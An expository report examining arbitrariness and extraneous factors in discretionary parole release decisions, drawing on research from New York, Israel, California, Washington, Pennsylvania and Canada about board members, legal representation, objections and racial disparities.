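# Arbitrariness and extraneous factors in discretionary parole release decisions

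## How discretionary parole works and what counts as arbitrary

Parole is release from prison before the sentence ends, on conditions that last until it does. Some systems set the release date by rule, but in discretionary parole release, a board or judge decides each case individually. Timor and Elisha (2021) recount in *Long Road to Freedom* that under the British ordinance of 1946, prisoners in Palestine could leave automatically after two thirds of their term. Israel abolished automatic release in 1954 and had boards decide each request individually. Discretionary parole is also common in the United States. Crowe (2026), in *Study finds static case factors outweigh persons' transformation*, describes a survey of 35 states that use it, conducted by the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group.

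Any such system leaves room for judgement. Researchers have long asked how much parole decisions depend on things that should not matter, such as who sits on the board, the prisoner's race or the hour of the hearing. They usually measure this with the grant rate, the share of decided parole requests that end in release. New York is a running example here because its rules are explicit and much disputed, and Israel is another because the best-known data on the timing of hearings come from there.

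### Who sits on a board, and what its members see

New York's parole board has up to 19 commissioners, whom the governor appoints to six-year terms with the senate's consent. Under *Section 259-B* (New York State Senate), each needs a degree and five years' experience in a field such as law enforcement, social work or psychiatry, or ten years' experience without the degree. For decades politicians treated the seats as patronage, according to Bolts' *Vacancies and Zombie Commissioners Leave Opening for Parole Reform in New York*. When former commissioner Carol Shapiro spoke to Gelardi (2024) for *'It's a Sham'*, three seats were vacant and 11 of the 16 sitting commissioners were serving past the end of their terms.

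An Israeli board is smaller, and a judge chairs it. Under section 32 of the country's 2001 parole law, translated in an appendix to *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), the other members are two professionals, from fields such as criminology, social work or education, and a prison officer who may take part but not vote. Panels change from day to day, so a prisoner whose hearing moves to a later date may face different people. Accounts differ on who decides. The law's wording denies a vote only to the prison officer, but Meier and colleagues write that the judge alone makes the decision, and *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) describes the other members as advisers. If practice follows the wording, what this research attributes to judges is partly the result of group decisions.

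In New York, prison staff write reports on the factors that the statute lists, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 259-E* sets out, and victims may add statements. At least two commissioners must then interview the prisoner and discuss each applicable factor, under the rule in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. Shapiro describes a less orderly process, in which commissioners barely had time to read the large stacks of paper they received, travelled to a parole office, usually spoke to the prisoner by video, and each heard close to 1,000 release cases a year. Among prisoners who answered a survey in New York Focus' *Inside New York's Grueling Parole Application Process* (2021), nearly half said they had less than 15 minutes to speak, and 68% did not believe that commissioners had read their submissions. The second figure shows only what prisoners believed, though it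 is consistent with Shapiro's account of the commissioners' side.

The board, the prisoner, a defence lawyer if there is one, and a lawyer for the Attorney General attend Israeli parole hearings. The Attorney General's lawyer may show the board confidential material that the prisoner never sees. On the two boards that Danziger and colleagues studied, a clerk supplied the details of each case only when the prisoner appeared. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day. The average case took about six minutes and the longest took 40.

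The contents of the file also limit what a board can take into account. *The Decision to Grant or Deny Parole* (Dawson, 1966) drew on observation of three American states in 1956 and 1957. Boards in Michigan and Wisconsin received progress reports, therapy reports and staff recommendations, while the Kansas board had little beyond a short description of the offence, the sentence and the disciplinary record. Board members in Michigan and Wisconsin put great weight on whether a prisoner's attitude had changed, but the Kansas board had almost no information from which to judge this.

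### What the board may weigh

New York's release standard has three parts, which are reprinted in a 2025 New York State Senate bill that would replace them. The board must consider whether there is a reasonable probability that the prisoner will stay within the law. It must also find that release is "not incompatible with the welfare of society" and that it would not "deprecate the seriousness" of the crime so much that it undermines respect for the law. The first part requires a prediction, the second could cover almost anything, and the third requires a view about punishment. The standard has no rule for cases where the parts conflict. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025), a New York University group that represents parole applicants and so is not neutral, calls the last two parts "incredibly arbitrary and vague".

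Commissioners have read these words in opposite ways. Shapiro thought her job was to assess whether a prisoner was ready to go home, since the sentencing judge had already dealt with the original crime. Colleagues told her they could never release certain prisoners. James Ferguson, another former commissioner, defended their approach in an interview quoted by Bolts. He said that some members of the public feel retribution is still owed, and he thinks this feeling counts. Gelardi reports that in hearing transcripts obtained by a prisoners' support group in 2021, commissioners cited the seriousness of the crime in most denials.

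The Israeli law is more detailed but not much more decisive. The board must be convinced that the prisoner deserves release and that release does not endanger the public. Section 9 directs the board to consider risk, prospects of rehabilitation and conduct in prison, and then lists ten kinds of information, from the circumstances of the offence to age and marital status. Section 10 adds punishment as a consideration in especially severe cases where early release would badly damage public trust in the justice system. Punishment counts for less as the prisoner serves more of the sentence, and the opinion of the state's Prisoner Rehabilitation Authority counts for more the earlier the release. The law does not rank risk against rehabilitation.

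In practice the boards seem to mix them. *Rehabilitation vs. risk* (2024) analysed documents from 306 Israeli cases and found that board decisions gave rehabilitation and risk similar weight, whereas the rehabilitation authority's recommendations followed rehabilitation factors alone. Boards also consider punishment, though less visibly. *Parole as resentencing* (2023) reports interviews with 20 chairs of Israeli boards, who spoke of keeping public confidence, keeping penalties proportionate and condemning an especially depraved character a second time. Some boards apply such reasons openly. Others present them as risk assessment or never formally acknowledge them, so a researcher who takes written reasons at face value will misjudge some of these decisions.

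Remorse is not on section 9's list, but it can decide a case. The main issue in the case of Moshe Katsav, the former president imprisoned for rape, was his failure to express regret. A board released him after he apparently expressed some in closed session, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Parole Board grants Katsav early release from 7 year rape prison sentence*. *The Catch-22 in Israel's Parole Law* explains that prisoners who keep denying their crimes, especially sex offenders, also tend to be excluded from treatment courses, which sharply reduces their chance of parole.

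Even a board that cared only about risk would have to decide how much risk is too much. Dawson found no fixed standard in any of the three states he studied. Boards wanted strong proof of reform from someone who might commit an assault, but accepted much less from a forger whose likely relapse was writing a bad cheque while drunk. They sometimes released people they expected to reoffend and held others they thought were safe. His fieldwork is now 70 years old, but neither the New York nor the Israeli statute sets a numerical threshold.

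Some states limit the parole board's discretion with guidelines, risk scores or a shift in the burden of proof. In most systems the Prison Policy Initiative surveyed, the applicant must show readiness for release. But in Hawaii, the board must release an applicant with a low risk score unless it has good cause to refuse, and in Colorado, only a majority of the full board can turn down an eligible prisoner with an approved parole plan.

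### What a refusal costs, and who can overturn it

When New York's parole board denies release, it must give the prisoner written reasons within two weeks, "in detail and not in conclusory terms", and set a date for reconsideration no more than 24 months away, according to Counsel Stack's text of *§ 259-I*. The reasons often give little detail. Bolts' *Nobody Knows What That Means* quotes a stock line from the decisions: "your positive programming to date is noted."

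Prisoners in Israel wait less time between hearings, but their sentences are also shorter. A refused prisoner can normally ask for another hearing only after six months, and must then show that circumstances have changed. The median sentence in Meier and colleagues' data was 14 months. Prisoners become eligible after serving two thirds of their term, so someone with the median sentence has less than five months left, and a refusal usually ends their chance of parole. There are exceptions, for instance when the board sets an earlier date or new facts come to light.

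A deferral keeps the prisoner inside while the board waits, often for a missing document. Timor and Elisha identify repeated postponements and late paperwork as the main causes of delayed release in Israel. Deferrals also complicate the statistics. Danziger and colleagues counted them as rejections, on the ground that the prisoner stays where he is, and they made up 48.4% of that category. On this count the boards rejected 64.2% of requests and granted about 36%. Leave the deferrals out, as undecided, and the share granted rises to about 52% of the same hearings. (Roughly a fifth of these requests concerned something other than parole, such as a transfer between prisons.)

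American federal courts review the procedure behind a parole refusal, not whether the refusal was right. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a chance to be heard and a statement of reasons were enough, adding that "The Constitution does not require more" (quoted in a later appeals court opinion on FindLaw). In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), an appeals court had found no evidence in the record to support two California refusals, but the Supreme Court treated that finding as irrelevant, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Habeas Review* (2011). The Ninth Circuit (2012) applied the same rule to a prisoner named McCoy, whom a district court had granted relief because the state had failed its own "some evidence" test. The appeals court held that this failure was no ground for federal relief.

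State courts go a little further. In *Matter of Karimzada v New York State Bd. of Parole*, the prisoner lost an administrative appeal against a 24-month hold and then a petition in state court. In another New York case, published on FindLaw, a judge found that the board had applied the wrong standard and ordered a new hearing. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law objects that a new hearing is generally the most a prisoner can win, and that the board may refuse parole again. Israeli law lets either side petition a panel of three District Court judges.

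Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to detect arbitrariness. A board can hear a prisoner and give lawful reasons, yet its decision may still have depended on which members were sitting that day. That influence is visible only when many decisions are compared, which requires clearly defined terms.

### Disparity, discrimination and noise

An *extraneous factor* is a circumstance that affects a decision although it has no legal or predictive bearing on the case. An example would be a case's place in the day's order of hearings, which Danziger and colleagues linked to the outcome.

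A *disparity* is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. *Discrimination* means treating otherwise similar people differently because of their group. Suppose prisoners from one ethnic group have more disciplinary reports on average. A board that treats every report alike will produce a disparity without itself discriminating, even if guards discriminated when they wrote the reports.

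Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same or equivalent cases. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide it into three kinds. Level noise arises because some deciders are more lenient on average than others. Pattern noise arises because deciders weigh the same features of a case differently. Occasion noise is variation in one decider's judgments from one moment to another.

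In an invented example, two board members, A and B, each receive copies of the same ten files. Files 1 to 5 describe prisoners with a grave offence long ago and spotless conduct since. Files 6 to 10 describe prisoners with a lesser offence and recent trouble in prison. A month later, A reads the ten files again without recognising them.

| Reading | Granted, files 1–5 | Granted, files 6–10 | Grant rate |
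|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reading | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% |
| B | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| A, a month later | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The level noise is the gap between A's 80% grant rate and B's 40%. B grants four fewer files in all, an average of two fewer per group of five. The whole difference is in the grave-offence files, whereas a uniformly stricter B would grant two fewer in each group. The gap in each group therefore differs from the average by two files, in opposite directions. This difference is the pattern noise, and it suggests that B holds an old crime against people more than A does.

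A's second reading shows the occasion noise. If file 3 went from grant to refusal and file 9 from refusal to grant, two prisoners in ten got a different answer, even though A's grant rate stayed the same. The second reading also changes the estimate of pattern noise, because B differs from A's first decisions on two files but from A's later decisions on only one. A single reading by each member therefore cannot cleanly separate a lasting difference in outlook from a temporary one.

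### When a difference of judgment is defensible

Some of this variation has legitimate grounds. Caplan's *What Factors Affect Parole*, a review of research on release decisions, contrasts two states. Around 1980, Pennsylvania released 80% of its prisoners at their first hearing, because the board regarded the judge's minimum sentence as the punishment for the crime and refused parole only for misconduct, danger or unfinished rehabilitation. Wisconsin's board gave more weight to the seriousness of the offence. Wisconsin had no minimum sentences, so its board had reason to treat the amount of punishment as still undecided. Differences in sentencing law could therefore lead the two boards to treat identical prisoners differently.

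The disagreement between Shapiro and Ferguson is harder to classify, because both served under the same New York statute and its text supports each position. Either position could be given as a reason in a written decision, whereas the fact that a case came up late in the morning could not. A workable test is that variation is arbitrary when its cause could not stand as a reason under the law that the board applies. Occasion noise is nearly always arbitrary by this test, but pattern noise often is not, since it may come from a real difference about what parole is for.

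Even if each commissioner's view is defensible, a prisoner's release still depends on which commissioners happen to sit, and that is no more a reason for a decision than the time of day. The fault lies more with a legislature that left the purpose of parole unsettled than with any commissioner's reasoning. It also calls for a different remedy, since rest breaks and smaller caseloads would not reduce the disagreement between Shapiro and Ferguson.

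### Why the assignment of cases matters

Outside an invented example, two members almost never decide the same files. Researchers have to compare A's record on A's cases with B's record on B's cases, and the cases may differ. Let A(a) be A's grant rate on A's own cases, B(b) B's rate on B's own, and B(a) the rate that B would have had on A's cases. Then:

A(a) − B(b) = [A(a) − B(a)] + [B(a) − B(b)]

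The first bracket is the difference between the members, and the second is the difference between their caseloads. Suppose A sits at an open prison and grants parole in 60% of cases, while B sits at a high-security prison and grants it in 30%. If B would have granted parole in 55% of A's cases, only five of the 30 points come from the difference between the members. But nobody observes B(a), the rate at which B would have granted A's cases, so the split can't be calculated from the raw gap.

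Random assignment solves the problem without anyone having to observe B(a). It makes the two members' caseloads alike on average, both in recorded traits such as the offence and in unrecorded ones such as how a prisoner comes across at the hearing. The second bracket then tends towards zero, although luck still matters in small samples. If both members have a true grant rate of 50%, the standard error of the gap between their observed grant rates is 22 percentage points with ten cases each and about two with 1,000 cases each.

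Parole boards rarely assign cases by lottery, so most studies rely on something close to chance, such as a rota or the order in which people arrive. Whether it is close enough depends on how the procedure actually worked. Danziger and colleagues say the arrival time of the prisoner's lawyer determined the order of cases in Israel, while officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order at random. The difference matters because lawyers who arrive early may have different kinds of clients from those who arrive late. Researchers can check whether recorded traits are evenly spread, but for unrecorded traits they have to rely on knowledge of the procedure. New York presents a more basic problem because commissioners decide in panels and the state publishes almost nothing about how individual members vote.

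Randomly assigning cases to members isolates differences in average leniency, but two members with equal grant rates may still release quite different people, as the ten files show. Researchers must compare members within each type of case to find pattern noise, and compare one member's decisions on similar cases at different times to find occasion noise. Race is a separate difficulty because it cannot be randomly assigned to prisoners. A racial gap in grant rates may persist even when every member hears the same mix of cases, and the gap alone cannot show whether the board treated similar people differently.

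## Case records: differences between board members, lawyers and objectors

When cases were not randomly assigned, a researcher can still adjust for the facts recorded in the case files. *Differences in Parole Decisions Associated with Decision-Makers* (Gottfredson and Ballard, 1966) described an early method for boards that set the length of prison terms. The researcher predicts each prisoner's term from the known facts of the case, then checks whether the differences between actual and predicted terms are associated with particular board members or look like chance.

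In an invented example, the facts of member A's cases predict an average term of 30 months, and those of member B's cases predict 40. A's prisoners actually serve 36 months on average and B's serve 41. A therefore adds six months to the predicted term and B adds one, so A appears harsher even though B's prisoners serve longer. Unlike random assignment, this method cannot account for differences between cases that the files don't record.

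### How far commissioners differ

The Parole Preparation Project, a group that helps people serving life sentences apply for parole, commissioned an analysis that matched the New York parole board's published hearing schedules with its published outcomes for nearly 20,000 hearings between January 2018 and January 2020. According to Bolts, panels that included Carol Shapiro granted release in more than 61% of the hearings they decided. Panels that included Ellen Evans Alexander, a former prosecutor and prison administrator, granted it in fewer than 41%. Three other commissioners sat on panels with release rates just over 50%. Across all the board's decisions in those two years, the difference between a 41% and a 61% release rate is more than 3,000 people.

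Chance cannot explain a gap of 20 percentage points. Shapiro's panels released more than 1,200 people, which implies about 2,000 hearings, and a release rate based on that many hearings has a standard error of about one point. Differences in caseload are harder to rule out, since Bolts mentions no adjustment for the offence, the prison record or anything else. The prison department says it selects panels at random, which would even out the caseloads over so many hearings. But Shapiro suspects that the board's leadership sometimes added her to notorious cases as "the token liberal", alongside two colleagues it expected to refuse parole. If she is right, she had harder cases and stricter colleagues than random selection would have given her, and the true gap is wider than the published one.

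Shapiro also left in 2019, so her record covers fewer months than Alexander's. This should matter little, because the annual release rates in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, by Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), fell by only two to four points between 2018 and 2019 in each of the three largest racial groups. Heller and colleagues urged the state to publish every commissioner's release rate. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), a bill introduced in January 2025, concerns the reporting of commissioners' voting rates, which would be even more useful.

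California's hearings leave long transcripts, which allow much better controls. Hong's (2023) dissertation, *Project Recon*, used language-processing software to extract the facts from 35,105 hearings of people serving life sentences between 2007 and 2019, about five million pages. After controlling for relevant case factors, Hong found that commissioners varied widely in how punitive they were, and that assignment to a particular commissioner significantly influenced the outcome. Hong also compared the grant rates of 52 commissioners with the range that chance alone would produce.

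Figures from a much smaller sample show how much grant rates varied between commissioners in California. *A Stone of Hope* (Bell, 2019) covers 426 hearings, held over 18 months from January 2014, of people serving life for crimes they committed as juveniles. One commissioner granted parole in 14% of 14 hearings and another in 74% of 23. These are raw rates based on small numbers. If every commissioner had granted parole at the sample's overall rate of 41%, a commissioner with 14 cases would grant two or fewer about 3% of the time, and among a dozen such commissioners at least one would do so about a third of the time. The 74% rate is harder to attribute to chance, because a commissioner with 23 cases would grant 17 or more only about once in 600 tries.

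Comparisons between periods are even weaker evidence of differences between board members. BINJ, a Boston non-profit newsroom, found that when the Massachusetts board considered prisoners serving life sentences, it granted parole in 26% of 392 decisions under one chair and 45.6% of 456 under another. But the chair is only one member, and the other members and the prisoners changed too.

Bell's transcripts also contain signs of pattern noise. Bell scored each candidate's rehabilitation from years since the last disciplinary report, participation in programmes, and education. The board granted parole to 19 of the 20 candidates at level nine, the highest, and refused 90 of the 92 at level zero. Between levels three and six, it granted parole to 82 and refused 76, which Bell likens to a coin-flip.

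The comparison is a little too strong because the score leaves out the crime, the psychologist's risk rating and everything the candidate said at the hearing, some of which the board can lawfully consider. Bell's team tried to rate candidates' insight into their crimes, since the board can refuse parole for lack of it, but could not do so reliably even after repeated discussion. But Bell fitted the score's weights to the board's own decisions, so outcomes in the middle of the scale are unpredictable even when each fact has the weight the board seems to give it.

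In one transcript, from 2015, a panel refused parole to a man whose only disciplinary report since 1996 was for possessing a mobile phone in 2012. The commissioner said that the incident made him "unpredictable". In another, from 2014, a panel released a man with a phone report from 2012 and a further report from 2011, and the commissioner stressed that he had no violent violations. The two files surely differed in other ways, but the commissioners interpreted the same kind of misconduct in opposite ways. The rules allow this. Commissioners cited an unstable or abusive childhood in 59% of refusals, although the Supreme Court's rulings on juvenile sentencing treat such a childhood as mitigating.

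### What a panel does to individual differences

Panels reduce the influence of any one member. Suppose that members vote independently, and that most would vote for release in 40% of cases but one lenient member would do so in 80%. If a two-person panel disagrees, the prisoner stays in prison, at least for now, so the table counts a split vote as no release.

| Who decides | Typical members only | With the lenient member | Gap |
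|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Three members, by majority | 35% | 54% | 19 points |
| Two members, who must agree | 16% | 32% | 16 points |

On the three-person panel, the lenient member decides the outcome only when the other two split. They split in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases, so a 40-point difference in votes changes the release rate by 0.48 × 40, or about 19 points. That is close to the gap between Shapiro's panels and Alexander's, which suggests that their own votes may have differed by about twice as much as the published rates. The difference in votes would be smaller if commissioners disagree mainly on borderline cases, where their colleagues are also likely to split.

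Requiring two members to agree narrows the gap slightly more, but it more than halves the typical rate, from 35% to 16%. A similar problem has arisen in New York, where panels normally have three members but staff shortages have reduced many to two. Heller and colleagues report that some of these two-member panels deadlocked.

A panel also cannot correct a tendency that all its members share. If a prosecutor's objection lowered every member's grant rate from 40% to 30%, the grant rate of a three-person panel would fall from 35% to 22%, a larger drop than any single member's.

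It is unclear how much California's panels reduce the effect of individual bias. Jennifer Shaffer, the board's executive officer, told CapRadio that at least two people must vote and agree at every hearing, so that individual bias "gets a little muted". Bell describes most decisions as made by a single commissioner who consults a deputy. Outsiders cannot check how much the second person matters because, as Laqueur and Venancio point out in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, commissioners deliberate in private and reveal only the final decision. Either way, the differences that Hong and Bell found remained after the second person had a say.

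Review by others does not even out the differences between board members either. In Bell's sample, the full board reversed an estimated 5% of grants and the governor 11%, but neither reversed a refusal. According to Caplan, at least two board members made most release decisions in Colorado in the mid-1980s, but by 2000 the state required only one.

### Does a lawyer change the decision?

Washington State has a Juvenile Board for people serving long sentences for crimes they committed before they turned 18. The law presumes release, so the board must find a person releasable unless the evidence shows that they are likely to break the law again even under supervision. But the state does not guarantee these prisoners a lawyer, so they must hire one, find a volunteer or speak for themselves.

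Beckett and Frost (2026), in *Juvenile Parole in Washington State*, coded 124 of the board's hearings, involving 81 people, from 2015 to August 2025. Their detailed results show that the board found people releasable in 27 of the 55 hearings where they represented themselves (49.1%) and 52 of the 69 where they had lawyers (75.4%). The gap is 26 points, with a margin of error of roughly 17 either way. The report's summary gives 40.5% and 70.5% instead, but those figures don't match the counts and would imply an overall rate of 57%, when the actual rate was 63.7%.

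One possible explanation is that people without lawyers more often faced a hostile prosecutor. The counts allow a check:

| | Prosecutor opposed release | No opposition noted |
|---|---|---|
| No lawyer | 3 of 13 releasable (23%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| Lawyer | 10 of 17 (59%) | 42 of 52 (81%) |

The gap between people with and without lawyers is 36 points in the first column and 24 in the second. The average weighted by the number of hearings in each column is 27 points, almost the same as before, so prosecutors' opposition does not account for the gap.

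Selection might explain why prisoners with lawyers were released more often. Much of the representation came from volunteers, including lawyers recruited by the Seattle Clemency Project, which was also a partner in the study. The project's stated mission is to help "reformed individuals", so it will tend to find clients whom the board would have released anyway. Lawyers also became easier to find after 2018, and the board released people more often at later hearings (74%) than at first ones (58%), so some prisoners may have appeared alone the first time and returned years later with both a lawyer and a better record. One woman told Beckett and Frost that at her first hearing, where she had no lawyer, a board member leaned over her and yelled that she should never be released. Her second hearing, with a lawyer, was calmer, but it came a few years later.

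Selection would have to be strong to produce the whole gap. If lawyers made no difference, and the board released 85% of strong candidates and 35% of weak ones, about 81% of the people with lawyers would have to be strong candidates, against 28% of those without, to reproduce the Washington figures. That is possible when volunteers choose their clients, but selection alone seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. Beckett and Frost considered their data insufficient for a regression controlling for other factors.

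The 73 people released had been out for an average of six years, and only one had a new felony conviction, for trying to evade a police officer. Seven went back to prison for nonviolent violations of their supervision conditions. These are too few failures for a useful comparison between lawyers' clients and everyone else, but there is no sign that lawyers reduced safety by persuading the board to release dangerous people.

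In California every candidate is entitled to a lawyer, so the comparison there is between lawyers the board appoints and lawyers the candidate retains. In Bell's sample the grant rate was 36% with an appointed lawyer and 62% with a retained one. Among the 286 candidates with at least three years free of disciplinary reports, a reasonable programme record and a high-school qualification, the rates were 52% and 74%. Comparing people with similarly good records reduces the gap only from 26 percentage points to 22.

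Bell's regression added controls for the type of crime, the prison's security level, opposition at the hearing and the psychologist's impression, among other things. A retained lawyer multiplied the odds of parole by about 3.4, enough to raise a 40% chance to 70%. The standard error implies a range of about 1.4 to 8 for that multiplier. Bell also dropped nine hearings as outliers, eight of them because the board's decision went strongly against the model's prediction. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, though Bell reports that the main findings held when she put the cases back. In Hong's much larger set of hearings, the quality of representation also predicted the outcome after controls for case factors.

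The way appointed lawyers were paid is a plausible reason for a real effect. At the time of Bell's study, the board paid them at most $400 for a case, including $75 to interview the client and $175 to appear at a hearing that could last more than six hours. It paid nothing for obtaining the original trial transcript, so lawyers seldom did. Bell recounts that the board rejected as unbelievable the account of the crime given by a candidate she represented, then granted him parole a year later once it had the transcript, which supported him. Some lawyers argued against their own clients. One told the board that it would be "disingenuous of me as his attorney to ask for parole".

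Even so, a family that can pay a lawyer can often also offer a home and a job, and may be more willing to pay when the case looks promising. Bell found that having housing and work arranged was not a significant predictor of release. But she could not measure insight or remorse, which might both attract a good lawyer and impress a board.

Later figures are consistent with this but not conclusive. Sawyer (2021), in *UnCommon Law challenges California's 'broken' parole hearing process*, reports data from a non-profit organisation that was suing the board over the quality of appointed lawyers. Appointed lawyers had 16,076 of the 18,139 hearings scheduled between January 2018 and January 2021, and their grant rate was less than half that of private lawyers. The board had meanwhile offered more training and raised the fee to $750, but results did not improve. The extra money may have been too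 little to change how lawyers worked, or the lawyers may have mattered less than the raw gap suggests. Other changes in the same years could also have hidden a benefit from the training and higher fee.

An older federal experiment suggests that a representative need not be a lawyer to help a prisoner. From October 1972 the United States Board of Parole let prisoners bring a representative, and most chose prison staff, relatives or friends. Beck (1974), in *The Effect of Representation at Parole Hearings*, compared 491 prisoners who brought someone with 609 who did not, using the board's guidelines to adjust for the offence and the risk of reoffending. Those with a representative served about a month and a half less. Bringing a parent made almost no difference, while prisoners who brought friends, a category that included former employers, served nearly four months less. Selection could easily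 explain this pattern, since a caseworker or former employer who agrees to speak for a prisoner probably already thinks well of him.

### Separating the lawyer from the client

Adding more controls will not fully solve the problem, because researchers can control only for factors that were recorded. Comparing the same person's hearings over time accounts for fixed factors, such as the original crime, but not for progress the person made between hearings.

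A lottery would deal with both. In a hypothetical example, a legal clinic draws 100 clients at random from 200 applicants. Of those drawn, 80 end up with a lawyer, while 20 of the others find one elsewhere. The board releases 62% of those drawn and 50% of the others. Since the two groups are alike on average, the draw raised representation by 60 percentage points and release by 12. For people whose representation depended on the draw, the effect of a lawyer is therefore 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points, provided that the draw affected release in no other way. Comparing people who had lawyers with those who did not would reintroduce selection bias.

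Some boards may already produce similar evidence. If a board appoints lawyers from a rota, each lawyer's clients should be similar on average, so lasting differences in outcome would reflect the lawyers. Those differences would show how much the quality of a lawyer matters, but not the effect of having one at all. That effect could be estimated if a state gave everyone a lawyer from a fixed date. Researchers could then compare the change in its grant rate with the change at a similar board whose rules stayed the same. Washington would be a natural place to try this, since Beckett and Frost recommend guaranteed counsel there.

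### When prosecutors and victims object

Washington's board found the prisoner releasable in 43.3% of hearings where its decision noted a prosecutor's opposition and in 70.2% of other hearings. In California, Bell estimated that a district attorney's opposition cut the odds of parole by a factor of 33 and a victim's by a factor of six. A candidate's 90% chance of parole would fall to about 21% if a district attorney objected and 60% if a victim did. The estimate for district attorneys is very imprecise, with a standard error compatible with a factor anywhere from six to almost 190, but even a factor of six is a large effect.

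Earlier studies reviewed by Caplan found much the same for victims and the public. In a sample of 200 Pennsylvania cases, victim input affected refusals more than any other factor, even after controlling for the board's guideline scores. A study of 316 violent offenders in Alabama found that refusals rose with the number of protest letters. A victim's presence had more effect than letters, and letters supporting the prisoner had little effect. In Nebraska, prisoners were four times less likely to get parole when members of the public opposed it at the hearing.

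Prosecutors and victims presumably object most often to release in the gravest cases, so the apparent effect of an objection may partly reflect the seriousness of the crime. Bell could control for the type of conviction but not for how cruel the crime was. This explanation could excuse the board in New York, where the seriousness of the crime is a lawful ground for refusal. Washington's board is supposed to judge present danger, so it would be at fault whether it was deferring to the prosecutor or punishing the old crime again. It could properly consider a prosecutor's knowledge of the prisoner's recent conduct, however, since that bears directly on risk.

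In the Washington data, Beckett and Frost could count an objection only when the board's written decision mentioned it. A board has more reason to mention an objection when it has decided to refuse parole, so some of the 27-point gap may reflect how the board writes its decisions.

Researchers can avoid these problems by writing the case files themselves. Caplan describes a New Jersey experiment in which Turpin-Petrosino randomly assigned simulated cases to ten hearing officers. The cases differed in whether they involved a plea bargain or aggravating factors, and the plea bargain had no effect. Researchers could isolate the effect of a prosecutor's letter in the same way, by putting it in half the copies of an otherwise identical file. However, officers may be less cautious when they know nobody will be released.

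## Case records: differences by race

In the New York Times article *For Blacks Facing Parole in New York State, Signs of a Broken System*, Winerip, Schwirtz and Gebeloff (2016) found that the state's parole board released one in four white men at their first hearing but fewer than one in six Black or Hispanic men. The analysis covered nearly 14,000 decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *NY Times finds racial bias in parole decisions*. The gap was especially striking among people convicted of minor property crimes such as shoplifting, where the board could hardly cite the gravity of the offence.

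The racial gap remained after controls for prior offences and the seriousness of the crime, according to the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *The Problem With Parole* (2023). However, the New York State Inspector General noted in *Racial Disparities in the Administration of Discipline in New York State Prisons* (2022) that the reporters had not reviewed prisoners' full arrest and disciplinary histories or checked whether they had completed required programmes.

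Newer figures cover all hearings, not only first ones. They come from the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2024), which the Center updated in May 2025:

| Period | People of colour released | White people released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | 33.4% of 33,585 | 40.4% of 16,481 | 6.9 points |
| 2022 | 29.8% of 3,826 | 40.0% of 2,012 | 10.2 points |
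| 2023 | 33.7% of 4,352 | 47.7% of 2,221 | 14.0 points |
| 2024 | 35.3% of 4,723 | 49.3% of 2,314 | 14.0 points |
| January–March 2025 | 34.0% of 1,288 | 47.6% of 670 | 13.6 points |

From 2022 to March 2025, the board released 33.2% of people of colour and 46.0% of white people, a gap of 12.8 points. With so many hearings, chance would rarely change the gap by more than a point or two. The gap widened because the release rate for white people rose while the rate for people of colour stayed almost the same.

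The Center says people of colour are 32% less likely to be released, but it divides the gap between the two release rates by their average. Dividing by the white rate, as readers would expect, gives 28%. WAER's *Report finds worsening racial disparities in New York parole process* (2025) calls the 32% a "percentage-point difference", which makes the gap look two and a half times its real size.

The Center also calculates that equal rates would have meant about 1,800 more grants to people of colour since 2022. The Center counted hearings, and some people had more than one, so fewer than 1,800 people may be involved.

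The board has since released people more often. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*, it granted release in 45% of 662 scheduled appearances in October 2025, compared with 39% of hearings in the first three months of the year. A higher overall rate does not necessarily narrow the racial gap, which grew by almost four percentage points between 2022 and 2023 while the overall rate rose by five.

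### Pennsylvania and Canada

In Pennsylvania's older records, Black and Hispanic men served no larger a share of their maximum terms than white men. Judges there set a minimum and a maximum term, and the parole board may release a prisoner at any time between the two. *Testing for Racial Prejudice in the Parole Board Release Process* (Anwar and Fang, 2012) covers 14,309 men who left prison from 1996 onwards and whose maximum terms ended by the end of 2001. The board held 40% of white men, 37% of Black men and 27% of Hispanic men until their maximum terms ended. On average, white and Black men served about 75% of their maximum terms, and Hispanic men served 69%.

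Canada publishes grant rates by race every year. Its main form of early release is day parole, under which people usually spend the day in the community and return to a halfway house at night. The Parole Board of Canada's *Performance Monitoring Report Summary 2024-25* (2026) gives five-year grant rates of 71.7% for Black prisoners, 72.5% for Indigenous prisoners and 80.7% for Asian prisoners.

The gap is wider in the share of people held in custody. Among men serving federal sentences, 68% of Indigenous men and 66% of Black men were in custody rather than on release, compared with 55% of white men. Grant rates may miss part of this difference because they count only cases that reach a decision. In 2024–25 there were 2,800 waivers and 7,930 postponements of federal reviews, compared with 14,481 completed reviews. If people in one group more often put off hearings they expect to lose, their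 grant rate will overstate their chances of release.

### What a raw gap leaves open

Applicants of different races may differ in ways that a board can lawfully consider. New York's prison department told the Times that Black prisoners were more often serving time for violent offences and that non-white prisoners were younger. Since the board may refuse parole because of the crime, it could apply the law the same way to everyone and still release one group less often.

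How much of a gap a single factor can explain depends on how much more common the factor is in one group and how much it changes the chance of release. If a violent conviction lowered the release rate from 50% to 30%, violent convictions would have to be 64 percentage points more common among people of colour to produce New York's 12.8-point gap by themselves (0.64 × 20 = 12.8), which is implausible. A factor that lowered the release rate from 60% to 10% would need to be only about 26 points more common.

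Equal release rates do not prove that a board is fair either. If one group's applicants had better records, a board that released both groups at the same rate would be holding that group to a stricter standard.

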